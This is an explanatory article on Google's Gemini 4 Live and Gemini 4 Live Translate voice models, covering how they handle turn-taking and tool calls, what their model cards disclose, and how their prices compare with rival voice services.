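# Google's Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate: What the Voice Models Do and How They Compare

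## What Google released and how real-time voice models work

Google released two AI speech models, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 2 December 2026. Gemini 4 Live holds spoken conversations and can take in video from a camera or screen as it does so. Gemini 4 Live Translate turns speech in one language into speech in another while the speaker is still talking. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced both models on Google's blog.

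Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate belong to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and both succeed earlier Google models with "Live" in the name. Google put speed first among the improvements. One measure of speed is time to first audio, the delay between the end of a user's speech and the first sound of the model's reply. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* that Google's figure for Gemini 4 Live is 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the figure for its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live. The gap between speakers in human conversation is typically around a fifth of a second.

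### From the microphone to the reply

A customer might ask a restaurant's booking app, which runs on a Live model, for a table for four on Friday. The app connects to the model through the Live API, Google's interface for streaming sound, video and text to and from its Live models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, so the app does not have to set up a new request for every sentence.

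The microphone measures the sound wave thousands of times a second. Claude Marketplaces' *gemini live api dev*, a listing of Google's guide for developers, gives the rates as 16,000 measurements a second for the customer's voice and 24,000 for the reply. A 2025 edition of the *Gemini Live API overview* lists 16 bits per measurement, so the voice comes to 32,000 bytes a second and the reply to 48,000. The same edition allows only one still image a second, so the model gets no picture of anything that happens between frames.

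The app sends the sound in short pieces while the customer is still speaking, so the server can start processing it immediately. However, the server can't yet detect whether the customer has finished.

End-of-turn detection is the step in which a system decides that the user has finished speaking. It usually relies on voice activity detection, software that classifies each moment of incoming sound as speech or non-speech. The simplest version ends the turn after a set length of non-speech, and choosing that length is a compromise. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, the model will interrupt a customer who says "a table for four on" and stops to think. A limit of 0.8 seconds gives the customer time to finish but delays every reply by at least 0.8 seconds, however fast the model is. More elaborate detectors also use the speaker's intonation, or whether the words so far make a complete sentence.

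According to Claude Marketplaces, developers using the Live API can leave turn detection to Google's servers, combine it with detection on the user's device, or choose push-to-talk. With push-to-talk, the user holds a button to talk and releases it to end the turn, which removes the guesswork but makes the conversation feel like using a walkie-talkie.

The model now generates its reply by predicting audio tokens, the small units into which the system divides sound, one after another. To check whether Friday is free, it sends a tool call, a request to outside software, in this case the restaurant's booking system. Whether the customer waits in silence for the result depends partly on a setting. Unlike older Live models, Gemini 3.8 Live carries on by default without waiting for the tool's result, according to documentation from Pydantic, a software company whose framework connects developers'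 programs to voice models. Pydantic's framework reverses that default and makes the model wait unless the developer asks otherwise, so the same model can behave differently in two apps. Gemini 4 Live can respond immediately while several tool calls run in the background, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026).

The app plays the first piece of the reply as soon as it arrives, while the model is still generating the rest. That piece may be only an opening phrase such as "Let me...", in which case the customer hears something quickly but waits longer for the answer.

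### Cascades and native audio models

The model in this example takes in and produces sound directly, which makes it a native audio model. The older design is a cascade, a chain of three programs: a speech recogniser writes down what the user said, a text model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply out. The delay after the user stops talking is then roughly a sum:

end-of-turn wait + final transcript + first phrase of the reply + first synthesised sound + network

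Each program in the chain has a reason to wait. The recogniser may still revise the last few words, because later sounds can change how it interprets earlier ones. The text model needs the transcript. The synthesiser works better with a whole phrase than with a single word, because the right intonation for the start of a phrase depends on how it ends. If the three programs take, say, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 seconds, the user waits 0.6 seconds in addition to the end-of-turn wait and network delay. Engineers reduce this delay by overlapping the stages. For example, they can start the text model on a provisional transcript and discard the model's output if the transcript changes.

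A native audio model replaces the three middle terms with one, the time from the end of the turn to the first sound the model generates. The total delay still includes the end-of-turn wait, network time, any time the model spends reasoning before it speaks, and any tool call the reply depends on. Network delay depends partly on the type of connection. Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Live API Development Skill*, a repost of Google's guide from the period of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, says the Live API supports only WebSockets and refers developers who want WebRTC, the usual standard for calls in a web browser, to partner companies. A lost packet on a WebSocket holds up all the data behind it, whereas a WebRTC call can skip the missing data and continue. Users won't notice the difference on a good connection, but they might on an unreliable one, such as on a train.

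Google's *Live API capabilities guide* also distinguishes native audio from an intermediate design called half-cascade, in which the model takes in sound directly but a separate synthesiser turns its reply into speech.

Native audio also preserves the speaker's tone, which a cascade with an ordinary transcript discards before the text model receives the words. A transcript of the word "fine" looks the same whether the speaker was pleased or furious. Google has offered a feature called affective dialog that adapts the reply to the user's emotional expression, but it is unclear whether Gemini 3.8 Live supports it. Google Cloud lists it for that model, while Pydantic says neither 3.8 model supports it and reports an error when a developer turns it on. The two may be describing different ways of accessing the same model.

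Cascades have advantages too. A developer can pick the best recogniser for Hindi and the best text model for medicine, replace either one later, and inspect or block a reply as text before anyone hears it. The Live API supplies transcripts of both sides of the conversation, which help with inspection but can't be used to block speech that has already been sent.

### When the user interrupts

Engineers call it "barge-in" when a user interrupts a machine that is speaking. For it to work, voice activity detection has to keep running while the reply plays. When the detector picks up speech, the server stops generating audio and the app stops playing it. A model can generate audio faster than it plays, so the app may be holding several seconds of unplayed reply. Unless the app discards that audio, the user will keep hearing the reply after the model has stopped generating it.

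When a user interrupts the model, the conversation's record can include words the user never heard. Suppose the model generates "We have a table at seven or at nine" and the customer cuts in after "seven" with "yes, that one". If the record holds the whole sentence, "that one" could mean either table. Pydantic stores a reply that the user cuts off as a separate, interrupted response, which at least marks it as incomplete.

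The other difficulty is false alarms. A cough, a television or a conversation at the next table can all sound like an interruption. Google partly addresses this with proactive audio, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes as a setting under which the model responds only to speech directed at the device. Despite its name, the setting mostly makes the model speak less. Proactive video, a separate feature that Google has added with Gemini 4 Live, lets the model speak about a camera feed without being asked. On 2.5 Flash, developers could turn on proactive audio as a preview feature. According to Pydantic, it is always on in both 3.8 models.

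The model's own voice can also cause problems when the microphone picks it up from a loudspeaker. Headphones mostly solve this. For speakers and wearable devices, Google has added automatic echo reduction to Gemini 4 Live Translate, McNeal reports.

### Google's earlier Live models

Google had offered native audio models for more than a year before this launch. Google's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* announced the general availability of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for AI developers. The post also introduced a test of live translation through headphones, at first only on Android phones in the US, Mexico and India.

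Google later released a separate model for translation. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasts it with turn-based systems, which wait for the speaker to finish. A continuous translator can start sooner, but it has to determine how much of a sentence it needs before it can safely begin. The model also has a narrower use than the conversational models. According to Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, it accepts only speech, outputs translated speech with a transcript, and has no tool calls or reasoning step.

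Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash live preview* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* list the same input limit for the conversational models, 131,072 tokens, but very different output limits. The table gives one change for each release.

| Date | Model | One change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | General availability on Vertex AI, after a public preview | Google |
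| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Output limit of 65,536 tokens, up from 8,192 | Google |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Translation that starts before the speaker has finished | Google |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Live | Tool calls that run in the background by default | Pydantic |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Background reasoning, which plain 3.8 Live lacks | Pydantic |
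| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live | Time to first audio under a third of 3.8 Live's | McNeal |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Translation starts in under two seconds, down from over three | McNeal |

Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that the two September models came out on the 15th. Gemini 3.8 Live was therefore Google's newest conversational voice model for only eleven weeks. It did no background reasoning and rejected any thinking level, the setting for how much reasoning a model does for a reply. Anyone who wanted more reasoning had to use the separate Extended Thinking version. Gemini 4 Live has an adjustable thinking level within a single model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live already had this setting, according to the developer guide that Remote OpenClaw reposted, although AlternativeTo presents it as new in Gemini 4 Live.

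### Where the two models are available

Google described the launch as a rollout that began on 2 December, so a product on the list did not necessarily have the new model for every user that day. For Gemini 4 Live, the places were these:

- The Gemini app, Google's general assistant. New voices there have local accents from the US, the UK, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil.
- Search Live, the spoken version of Google Search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*, reported on launch day that it was already running on the new model.
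- Antigravity, Google's coding tool, where the model powers a voice mode for brainstorming, programming and debugging.
- Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and the Live API.

Google also released Gemini 4 Live Translate in AI Studio and the Live API. Ordinary users can get it in the Google Translate app on Android and iOS. In Google Meet, the company's video-call service, it launched first for people who pay for a Google AI subscription. Business and Workspace customers, the organisations that buy Google's office software, "will have to wait a little longer", according to McNeal.

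Search Live had the new model on 2 December, but Google had announced but not yet released the product's most visible new feature, which shows text and pictures on the screen alongside the spoken answer. Schwartz reports that Google plans to bring the feature to users worldwide over the coming weeks.

The eyewear was not yet on sale when McNeal listed it among the places where both models were rolling out. Google was only taking pre-orders, which Izadi (2026) announced on 12 November in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. Samsung engineered the glasses, which have a 12-megapixel camera, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed them. They go on sale on 10 December, according to *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026), a report from ケータイ Watch, a Japanese news site about mobile phones. Shops in the US will sell every model from both brands,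 and shops in South Korea will sell only those from Gentle Monster.

The glasses work only with US and South Korean accounts, as Kowalski (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* the day after the launch. Importing a pair will therefore not get around the limit. A British user can get one of the new British-accented voices in the Gemini app but cannot use the glasses with a British account.

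## What Google's documents say about the two models

Google publishes a model card with most of its AI models. This short document describes what the model takes in and produces, how Google built and tested it, and where it tends to fail. Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate share one card, which Google released on 2 December under the name Gemini 4 Audio. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, an entry in a software directory, summarises the card's technical details. TrustList labels the entry not yet independently verified, but most of the details fit other documents from Google.

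They also look similar to the cards from Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, for two earlier models: *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026).

| | Gemini 4 Live | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | December 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Basis | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro, with abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
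| Input | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, text |
| Output | Audio, text | Audio, text | Audio, text |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | 64K tokens | 64K tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2025 | Not on the card | January 2025 |
| Source | TrustList | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |

The context window is how much material the model can consider at once. In a voice session, that includes the speech on both sides, any images and the results of tool calls. Google's cards list "128K" where its developer pages give the exact figure, 131,072, so TrustList's 128,000 is probably the same limit, rounded. If so, Gemini 4 Live has no more room for a long conversation than 3.1 Flash Live had in March.

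A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends, or mostly ends. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, also lists January 2025 for the Live API. The model's built-in information was therefore 23 months old at launch, and older than Gemini 3 Pro. For anything more recent, the model depends on a web search or data from the app.

### A Gemini 4 model built on Gemini 3 Pro

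The basis is the surprising item in the table. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November 2026, less than three weeks before the launch of Gemini 4 Live. It described Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for "agentic workflows", jobs in which a model carries out a series of steps using software tools.

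The "4" in Gemini 4 Live's name doesn't reliably indicate which model it is built on. Google built earlier voice models numbered 3.1 and 3.5 on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 Live is still based mainly on that model. Test results for Gemini 4 Argon, the general-purpose model that Google released in October, therefore don't apply to Gemini 4 Live, and buyers can't assume that the voice in the Gemini app reasons as well as Argon.

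"Based on" is also a loose term. Google describes 3.1 Flash Live as Gemini 3.1 Flash with native audio, and it uses "Flash" for its smaller, faster models. Yet the card lists Gemini 3 Pro, which sounds much larger, as the basis. One possible explanation is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's outputs so that it gains some of the large model's abilities but stays small and fast.

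Google may have brought in Hydrogen's abilities in a similar way, or by reusing some of its training data. TrustList's wording fits either. Hydrogen may well have contributed tool use, since Google designed it for that kind of work, but this is a guess. Hydrogen is harder to look up than Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had an entry for Argon on 23 November but none for Hydrogen.

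### What happens in a Live API session

A Live API session begins when the app connects and sends its settings, which include the choice of model, written instructions and a list of tools the model may call. An app on a customer's phone must prove that it has permission to connect, but a permanent key stored on the phone would be easy to steal. The developer guide that Remote OpenClaw reposted lists "ephemeral tokens" for this purpose, which are keys that expire after a short time.

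According to the guide to gemini_ex, a software library for the Live API, Google's documentation may list a new model before Google has enabled it for every developer. A developer without access can't connect and gets error 1008, with a message that the model "was not found" or doesn't support this kind of session. In a model's first week, this error may mean only that the rollout hasn't reached the developer yet.

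Once the session is open, the app can send typed text as well as microphone sound and camera images. Firebase says the Live API can't accept PDFs or produce structured output such as JSON, a format that other programs can read reliably. An app that needs the customer's request in separate fields has to get them from a tool call.

The settings also affect how readily the system detects the start and end of a turn. By default, Google Cloud gives the older Gemini 2.5 Flash model low sensitivity to the start of speech and high sensitivity to the end. This makes the model less likely to mistake background noise for speech, but more likely to treat a pause for thought as the end of a turn. Google Cloud plans to discontinue that model on 13 December 2026.

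Every session has limits, and Google closes the connection when an app exceeds one. One limit is the context window, which video fills far faster than sound. If a second of sound takes 25 tokens and a camera image takes 250, a window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 85 minutes of sound alone, but less than eight minutes of sound with one image a second.

Remote OpenClaw lists three features that help with this. Context compression shrinks the older part of the conversation to make room for more, though it may remove an early detail that matters later, such as a nut allergy mentioned in the first few minutes. A "GoAway" signal warns the app that the server is about to close the connection, and session resumption lets the app reconnect and continue the same conversation.

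The Live API's tools also vary by model. Firebase lists Google Search, Google Maps and function calling, which covers any tool the developer supplies. However, Google's page for 3.1 Flash Live marks Maps as unsupported.

### Changing a booking by voice

The restaurant customer from earlier now has a table for four on Friday, and calls up the app again: "Can you move my table to Saturday, same time, and make it six people?" The developer has given the model three tools, one to find a booking, one to list free tables and one to change a booking. The session might then go like this:

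1. The system detects the end of the turn. The model sends two tool calls at once, one for the customer's Friday booking and one for every free table for six on Saturday.
2. While the calls run, the model says "Let me look at Saturday for you."
3. The app passes the two requests to the restaurant's booking system. The first takes 0.8 seconds and the second 1.2. Since they run side by side, both results are back after 1.2 seconds instead of 2.
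4. The Friday booking was for 7:30. On Saturday there are tables for six at 7:00 and 8:00, so the model offers those.
5. The customer picks 8:00, and the model sends the third tool call, to change the booking.
6. The booking system confirms the change, the app returns the result and the model tells the customer.

The model never accesses the booking system directly. The app decides whether to carry out each tool call, so the developer can add checks, such as whether the customer is logged in to the account that made the booking.

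Background tool calls matter in step 2. Remote OpenClaw's guide describes tool use in 3.1 Flash Live as synchronous, meaning the conversation waits for the result. The customer would hear nothing for 1.2 seconds, or much longer if the booking system were slow. Gemini 4 Live can run the calls in the background, so it can acknowledge the request straight away and could then ask whether anyone in the party needs a high chair.

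Background calls can cause errors. If the customer says "sorry, I meant Sunday" while the Saturday search is still running, the app has to cancel that search or make sure a late result for Saturday isn't presented as an answer about Sunday. Step 5 is riskier because, if the model can talk while the change is under way, it may say "that's all done" before the booking system has accepted it, and someone else may have taken the table in the meantime. A developer could let searches run in the background but make the model wait for anything that changes a booking or takes a payment.

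### Thinking levels

A thinking level controls how much intermediate reasoning the model does, which the user doesn't see or hear. "Is Saturday free?" needs almost none. "Find an evening next week when all six of us can come" needs more, because the model has to track several people's constraints and compare them with the free tables.

Reasoning takes time, which a customer on a phone call hears as silence. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that switching 3.1 Flash Live from the High reasoning level to Minimal cut its response time from 2.98 seconds to 0.96, but lowered its score on a set of spoken reasoning questions from 95.9% to 70.5%.

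With the two separate 3.8 models, a developer had to predict the kind of conversation before connecting. The adjustable level in Gemini 4 Live suits a restaurant where most callers ask simple questions but those with large parties ask more complicated ones.

A lower thinking level reduces the time the model itself spends working. A background tool call doesn't speed up the booking system, but it lets the model keep talking to the customer during the wait.

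### Safety tests, known limitations and severe risks

TrustList's entry covers specifications and availability, but has no safety scores, known limitations or statement on severe risks for Gemini 4 Audio. Google's audio cards for earlier voice models have some information on these subjects, but very little on safety tests.

For 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind describes automated and human evaluations during and after training, further human evaluations by specialist teams, and ethics and safety reviews before release. It also mentions red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The policies behind these tests cover six kinds of harmful output:

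- sexual abuse of children
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide
- harassment
- sexually explicit material
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

The card gives no test results. It has no failure rate, count of test prompts or comparison with an earlier model. Google also doesn't say whether the testers spoke or typed their requests. This matters because a native audio model might refuse a typed request but respond differently when the same words come from someone who is sobbing or from a television in the room. The August card for 3.5 Live Translate describes the tests in the same general terms and also gives no numbers.

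The translation cards are more informative about known limitations. According to Google DeepMind, 3.5 Live Translate's voice may change after a long pause, or the model may keep using one voice when several people speak in quick succession. The model can have trouble identifying the language when the speaker has a non-native accent, when two languages are similar, or when someone switches quickly between languages. Some background noise also gets past the filter.

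An earlier version from June, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), also warned that the translated voice might change gender. Google had removed that warning by August, possibly because it had fixed the problem, but the August card doesn't mention a fix. The card for 3.1 Flash Live lists no limitations of its own and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, so it gives developers no information about failures specific to conversation, such as talking over the user.

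Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Google didn't report separate tests of 3.1 Flash Live against these levels. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and found that that model reached none of them. Google assessed 3.1 Flash Live as less capable than 3.1 Pro, so it concluded that the voice model was unlikely to reach them either.

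The reasoning is sensible for something like biological weapons, where the danger comes mostly from expert knowledge and planning, and a weaker model adds little by speaking its answers aloud. It is less convincing for harms that depend on the voice itself, such as talking a frightened pensioner into a bank transfer, because a model that is worse than 3.1 Pro at chemistry could still be better at this kind of persuasion. Google also doesn't publish the scores behind "less capable", so readers can't check the ranking.

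By August Google had changed the argument slightly. It compared 3.5 Live Translate with both 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and stated that the translation model had no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risk. This argument is somewhat better because it addresses the abilities that matter and doesn't rely only on a general ranking, but the August card has no results to support it.

The comparison is harder for Gemini 4 Live because some of its abilities come from Hydrogen, which is newer than any of these models. An argument based on 3.1 Pro would require evidence that Hydrogen didn't make the voice model more capable than 3.1 Pro in any dangerous respect. An argument based on Gemini 4 Argon would be simpler, provided that Argon itself stayed below the relevant levels.

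Argon at least has been examined much more fully. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs from page 21 to page 31. It has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests. The June card for 3.5 Live Translate is four pages long, with one paragraph on severe risks.

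### Gaps in the documents

The earlier audio cards give no parameter count, the usual measure of a model's size. For architecture, training data and hardware, they refer readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google introduced that card as more informative than its predecessors, but it dates from four months before 3.1 Flash Live, so it is unlikely to specify how much recorded speech Google used to train the voice models, in which languages, or whose speech it was. TrustList notes that the Gemini 4 Audio card also leaves out the price.

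The other weakness is the test conditions. Google's card for 3.1 Flash Live reports a score of 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench, a test of linked tool calls for travel bookings, up from 71.5% for the previous model. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could handle the restaurant customer. Google used a synthesiser to turn the written test's prompts into speech, so they contain no hesitation, kitchen noise or corrections such as "sorry, I meant Sunday". The test also has a fixed context, so an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of the conversation as it would with a real caller. Google ran the test itself and showed scores only for its own models, so the result can't be used to compare them with rivals.

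For its other two tests, Google used results from outside companies. Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data and tests for AI models, ran Audio MultiChallenge, which measures how well a model follows instructions and copes with corrections over a long conversation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1%, just ahead of the 34.7% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5, though only at the High thinking level. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, ran Big Bench Audio. Google's own chart shows a rival, Step-Audio R1.1, in first place on that test, with 97.0% to Google's 95.9%.

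The card describes Big Bench Audio inconsistently. In the text, Google says it tests skills such as captioning sounds and identifying accents, but the chart labels it "Speech Reasoning". The chart's label is more accurate, because the questions are spoken logic and counting puzzles. The 95.9% score therefore doesn't measure how well the model identifies accents.

Google's documents are most reliable on matters that Google decides, such as the context window size, the formats the Live API accepts and the shutdown date for an old model. Developers can also check most of these by connecting to the model, but they can't check a safety evaluation that has no published results. A score on synthetic speech is only a rough guide to how well the model will perform with a caller on a noisy street.

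## Rival voice services and what each charges

The main alternatives to Gemini 4 Live for voice agents that answer phone calls come from OpenAI, ElevenLabs, xAI and Phonic. They charge in different units and leave different things out of their listed prices, so the service with the lowest listed price may not cost the least.

### OpenAI's voice models

OpenAI sells developers two lines of voice model. It introduced the newer one, GPT-Live, in ChatGPT and then opened it to developers on 10 September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

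GPT-Live-1 is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI, it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. Because one model processes incoming and outgoing sound together, it can also respond differently to a listener's "mhmm" and to "no, stop". A system that relies only on voice activity detection may treat both as interruptions. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. That figure comes from a customer OpenAI chose to feature, and the comparison wasn't with Gemini.

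GPT-Live-1 is somewhere between a native audio model and a cascade. One model handles the speech but passes difficult reasoning and tool calls to a text model, which the developer chooses. A restaurant could use a cheap model for bookings and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or another company's model, for complaints. With Gemini 4 Live, a developer could write a tool that calls a second model, but GPT-Live-1 has this built in. GPT-Live-1 also accepts a list of words to expect, such as the names of dishes.

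OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists no image or video input for the model, so a caller couldn't point a phone at a menu and ask about it. The model's knowledge cutoff is July 2025, six months later than Gemini 4 Live's.

On 20 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had since released GPT-Live-1.1, which recognises letters and numbers more reliably (*GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). This should help with booking references and phone numbers.

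OpenAI's other line, gpt-realtime-2.1 and the smaller gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, consists of native audio models that take turns with the user. In 2025, developers using this line could set a turn to end after a fixed silence or choose a detector that also used the user's words to detect the end of a turn. They could connect directly to a phone line or use WebRTC, which was not an option on Google's Live API.

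### ElevenLabs, xAI and Phonic

ElevenLabs is best known for synthetic voices. In 2025 its platform for voice agents was a cascade with a fourth component, a model that decided when the agent should speak. Developers could choose a text model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or use their own. A restaurant could therefore switch text models and keep the voice its customers know, which Gemini 4 Live doesn't allow.

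xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a voice interface to developers in December 2025. It offered a speech-to-speech model with xAI's own turn detector, and the model could search posts on the social network X. Its newer voice model is Grok Voice 3.0.

Phonic, a much smaller American company that specialises in voice agents, also sells a speech-to-speech interface. Its current model is Phonic 1.1, whose main advantage over Gemini 4 Live is a higher score on customer-service tasks.

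### List prices

Gemini 4 Live costs the same as Gemini 3.8 Live, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026), a commentary on a Czech site, lists the rates as $0.005 per minute of incoming audio and $0.018 per minute of speech from the model.

These correspond to reported rates of $3 per million input audio tokens and $12 per million output. The Rogue Marketing (2026) gives 25 tokens a second for Gemini's text-to-speech output, and the same rate fits the Live prices:

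- Input: 25 tokens × 60 seconds = 1,500 tokens, which cost $0.0045 at $3 per million.
- Output: another 1,500 tokens, which cost $0.018 at $12 per million.
- Total: $0.0225.

The output figure matches Google's price exactly, and the input figure matches if Google rounds it to a tenth of a cent. At 32 tokens a second, the rate Google has used when a Gemini model analyses a recording, the input would cost $0.0058, which wouldn't round to $0.005.

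OpenAI counts audio tokens differently from Google. In 2025, its realtime models used 10 tokens per second of the user's speech and 20 per second of the model's. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists gpt-realtime-2.1 at $32 per million input audio tokens and $64 per million output. The input rate is more than ten times Google's, but if OpenAI still counts tokens as it did in 2025, a minute of input costs only about four times as much.

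The last price column of the table assumes that both sides make sound for the whole minute.

| Service | Listed or reported price | One minute of two-way sound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live | $0.005 a minute in, $0.018 out | $0.0225 | AI Founders |
| GPT-Live-1 and 1.1 | $0.05 a minute, plus the text model and tools | $0.05 | OpenAI |
| gpt-realtime-2.1 | $32 per million audio tokens in, $64 out | $0.096 | OpenAI |
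| gpt-realtime-mini (2025) | $10 per million audio tokens in, $20 out | $0.03 | OpenAI |
| ElevenLabs | About $0.08 a minute, plus the language model | $0.08 | AI Founders |
| Phonic 1.1 | $0.065 to $0.07 a minute | $0.065 to $0.07 | AI Founders |
| xAI voice interface (2025) | $0.05 a minute | $0.05 | xAI |

The rows marked 2025 are launch prices for earlier models, so a buyer should check them before relying on them.

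The published comparison between companies came from VentureBeat, a technology news site, not Google. AI Founders credits VentureBeat with the per-minute figures for ElevenLabs, Phonic and OpenAI. VentureBeat puts gpt-realtime-2.1 at $0.066 to $0.11 a minute, a range that includes the table's $0.096. Its figure for GPT-Live-1, $0.055 to $0.07, is slightly above OpenAI's $0.05, presumably because it includes some cost for the text model.

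Google's low price predates Gemini 3.8 Live, though AI Founders writes that Google introduced it with that model in September. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Pricing of Speech to Speech live model*, quotes the same two per-minute rates for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which came out in March. Google's audio rates have risen by about 40% since Gemini 2.0 Flash Live and a September 2025 preview of 2.5 Flash Native Audio, though the models have improved a lot. A reply to Saif_Kharouf in *Pricing and usages for S2S (speech to speech) models* lists $2.10 for audio input and $8.50 for audio output on both of those earlier models.

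### What a ten-minute call costs

Suppose a customer's call to the restaurant lasts ten minutes. The customer speaks for four minutes, the model speaks for four, and neither speaks for the other two. The model replies 20 times, and the app sends microphone audio throughout the call.

| Part of the bill on Gemini 4 Live | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of incoming sound | 15,000 at $3 per million | $0.045 |
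| Four minutes of speech from the model | 6,000 at $12 per million | $0.072 |
| **Basic bill** | | **$0.117** |
| Extra for thinking, at 500 tokens a reply | 10,000 at $4.50 per million | $0.045 |
| Extra for one minute of camera images | 15,000 at $3 per million | $0.045 |
| Extra if Google bills earlier turns again | 199,500 at $3 per million | $0.599 |

The basic bill comes to about 1.2 cents a minute, roughly half the headline figure, because the model isn't speaking the whole time.

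Silence costs less on Gemini 4 Live than on GPT-Live-1. The two quiet minutes cost $0.009 on Gemini 4 Live, even if Google charges for them in full, and $0.10 on GPT-Live-1. OpenAI counts time as active even when both sides are silent or the text model is working, and muting the microphone doesn't stop the charge. OpenAI also lists a lower standby rate of $0.02 a minute, but an ordinary pause in conversation doesn't qualify for it.

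**Video** could cost more than the sound. The table's estimate is based on one image a second at 250 tokens each, charged at the same rate as audio, which was how Google priced images on 2.0 Flash Live. Leaving a camera on for all ten minutes would then add $0.45. AI Founders cites figures from OrcaRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different AI models, which put the session limit at two minutes with video and 15 with sound alone. With that limit, the app would have to keep reconnecting to use video for the full ten minutes.

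**Thinking** tokens are billed at the text output rate of $4.50 per million. How much they add depends on the questions. A fairly simple call might use 500 per reply, though that number is a guess. For a voice workload that needed a lot of reasoning, AI Founders reports that Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $4.15 an hour for Gemini 4 Live at its High thinking level, or about $0.69 for ten minutes.

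The largest uncertainty is whether Google bills repeatedly for earlier turns. According to the forum post, Google's price page describes a charge on every turn for all the tokens in the context window. The developer asked Google whether this includes audio from earlier turns, and whether the per-minute price already covers it.

If Google also charges for earlier sound with each reply, the bill grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Each turn in the birthday call adds 1,050 tokens of sound. The second reply would include a charge for 1,050 old tokens, the third for 2,100, and the twentieth for 19,950. Over the whole call, these charges would cover 199,500 old tokens, almost ten times as many as the call itself contains. At the input rate, they would raise the total bill from $0.12 to $0.72.

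Context compression would reduce the extra charge only if it were set to start early. The developer on the forum had set it to begin at 25,000 tokens, but the whole birthday call uses 21,000. If the app instead kept the old conversation to 8,000 tokens throughout, the extra charge would fall from $0.60 to about $0.38.

gpt-realtime-2.1 also charges for earlier turns again, but only $0.40 per million for audio tokens it has cached, an eightieth of the normal input rate. On this call that would add about three cents. A developer can find out what Google does by running a long test call and comparing the bill with the token counts that the Live API returns.

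### Is Gemini 4 Live a third of the price?

The claim holds against some rivals. On the table's per-minute figures, ElevenLabs costs about 3.6 times as much as Gemini 4 Live, excluding the language model the restaurant would also have to pay for, and gpt-realtime-2.1 costs 4.3 times as much. GPT-Live-1 costs only 2.2 times as much, excluding its text model, but it is billed by session length rather than by the amount of speech. The birthday call would therefore cost at least $0.50, more than four times Gemini's basic bill.

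Gemini has little price advantage over OpenAI's cheaper tier. At the 2025 rates for gpt-realtime-mini, the customer's four minutes of speech would cost $0.024 and the model's four minutes $0.096. The total is $0.12, compared with $0.117 for Gemini, if OpenAI doesn't charge for the silence. This supports reports that gpt-realtime-2.1-mini costs about as much as Gemini, provided that OpenAI kept the older model's rates. A restaurant that wants a cheap voice service for simple bookings would therefore save almost nothing by choosing Google, so speed and accuracy are better reasons to choose between them.

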